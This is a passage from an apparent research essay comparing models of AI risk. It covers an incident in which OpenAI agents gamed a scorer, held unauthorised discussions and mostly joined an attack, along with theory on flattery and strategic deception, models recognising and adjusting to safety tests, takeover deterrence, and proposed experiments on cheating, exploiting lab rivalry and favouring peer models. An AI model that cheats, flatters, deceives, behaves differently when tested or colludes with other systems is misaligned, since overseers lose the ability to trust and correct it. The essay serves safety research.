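Much of the July activity resulted from the agents' mistaken belief that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not built such a check. Within hours, the agents had found a way to produce the answers they needed. Someone who knew their goal and the true rules would have wrongly predicted that they would submit the answers and stop.

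Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Traps*, argue that much misaligned behaviour comes from mistaken beliefs. In their theory, an AI can consider only a limited set of models of the world, none of them correct. It adopts whichever model best fits the data its own actions produce, then does what is best according to that model. Misaligned behaviour can therefore become an equilibrium if it keeps producing data that seem to justify it.

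An AI can learn to flatter users if it cannot distinguish their approval from accuracy. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that users approve of 80% of the answers that agree with them and 60% of those that correct them. The AI will treat agreeing as the more accurate policy, and if its developers increase the penalty for inaccurate answers, it will have even more reason to agree. Xu and colleagues extend the theory to strategic deception, which they say can persist however large the real penalties are. They report that experiments on six families of models support their predictions, with safe behaviour appearing only within limited ranges of reward.

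The AI in this theory is still a player, since it has goals and chooses what seems best, but it may behave as a risk function would predict. In the first section's example, success was worth 10 to the AI, its outside option was worth 3, and it made no attempt when its chance of success was 20%. If it is wrongly convinced that its chance is 50%, it always makes the attempt. If its developers then cut the true chance from 40% to 20%, the probability of disaster falls from 40% to 20%, instead of to zero, because better defences make the attempt less likely to succeed but don't deter it.

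An offer might still work, because an outside option above 5 would change this AI's choice. Modellers therefore need to know what the AI believes as well as what it wants. So do developers who count on deterrence, since a defence will not deter an AI that misjudges it or has never heard of it.

### When a rate is good enough

An AI may also fail to act on what it knows about the consequences of an action. The online essay *training agents on the aftermath of their actions* gives the example of a model that can explain how a company responds to a security incident, but gives this little weight after struggling for a long time to overcome an obstacle. Similarly, in one of Payne's games, Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's false alarms might conceal preparations for a real strike, but still predicted that GPT-5.2 would only make a threat, and lost.

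A probability may describe such a system better than a set of payoffs does. A company could count how often the system misbehaves per thousand tasks and use that rate as its risk function, without a theory of the system's aims. This would work well as long as the system's circumstances stayed the same.

The July incident shows how quickly a rate can change. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, and only about 1,200 took part in the unauthorised discussions. But among 533 agents that were active in those discussions once the attack was under way, over 90% soon joined the attack. A risk function could allow for this, but only if someone had included beforehand the chance that agents would find each other.

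A rate measured in tests may not apply elsewhere either. According to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, Neo Research found that Kimi K2.6 recognised a misalignment test and adjusted its responses in 60% of cases, compared with 39% for GLM 5.1 and 17% for DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The researchers attributed V4 Pro's low score to weaker reasoning. Cobben and colleagues found signs of such awareness in only 0.34% of the reasoning they sampled. Their scenarios mostly concern other people's decisions, and may be harder to recognise as tests than stories that threaten the model's own survival.

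A model that adjusts to a test is behaving like a player, but here too it can be wrong about the rules. OpenAI describes how a model may recognise that it is being tested on whether it refuses dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that the test rewards obedience.

No AI has yet attempted a takeover, but this does little to show which kind of model is right, because both predict no attempts while capabilities are limited. Their predictions would start to differ as the chance of success grew, when relying on the wrong model would be more dangerous.

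### Tests that would tell the two apart

Researchers could look for the same kind of decision at much lower stakes. Suppose an agent has an impossible task and can either cheat or honestly report that the task can't be done. The researchers vary the chance that cheating succeeds and the credit for an honest report, which is the agent's outside option. If successful cheating is worth 10 to the agent and failed cheating is worth 0, a player should behave as follows.

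| Chance that cheating succeeds | Credit for an honest report | What a player does |
|---|---|---|
| **40%** | 3 | Cheats |
| **20%** | 3 | Reports honestly |
| **20%** | 1 | Cheats |

An agent that cheats out of habit would cheat at about the same rate in every row. An agent that responds only to the strength of the safeguards would cheat less in both lower rows. Only a player would change its behaviour between those two rows, where the safeguards are identical but the outside option differs, and a risk function fails on this same comparison.

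Real agents would not switch so neatly, so researchers would compare how often they cheat in each condition. By the usual statistical standards, they would need about 200 runs per condition to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%. That is small compared with the thousands of decisions in Cobben and colleagues' benchmark.

In such an experiment, researchers should leave the agent's goals out of its instructions, or they will only learn how well it plays a part. They should ask separately what it believes about its chances, since an agent with false beliefs may appear to ignore incentives. They should also reword the task to see whether the result depends on phrasing, and make the task realistic enough that the agent does not treat it as a test. Deadlines in the nuclear games and exhausted budgets in the July incident both changed what the systems had to lose, but each also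 changed other things.

Another experiment could test whether an AI would exploit a rivalry between developers. In the two-lab example, the AI could break a safety pact by offering one lab help that the lab could use only after leaving the pact. Researchers could place an agent in a simulated company that belongs to such a pact, and vary whether the company has a rival and whether the agent would gain if the pact collapsed. An agent that was only eager to help would offer much the same help in each case. If the agent made more offers when it stood to gain from the collapse, that would be direct evidence for the most worrying assumption in the AI-as-player models.

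Researchers could also ask an agent to monitor other systems and change only which company the prompt says built them. The rest of the prompt would have to stay the same, because Kim's models changed their guesses after a few words about their opponents. The July agents' behavior doesn't show whether the company matters. They were generally inclined to help those they called their "peers", but nearly all of those peers were copies of one model, and the rest came from the same company.
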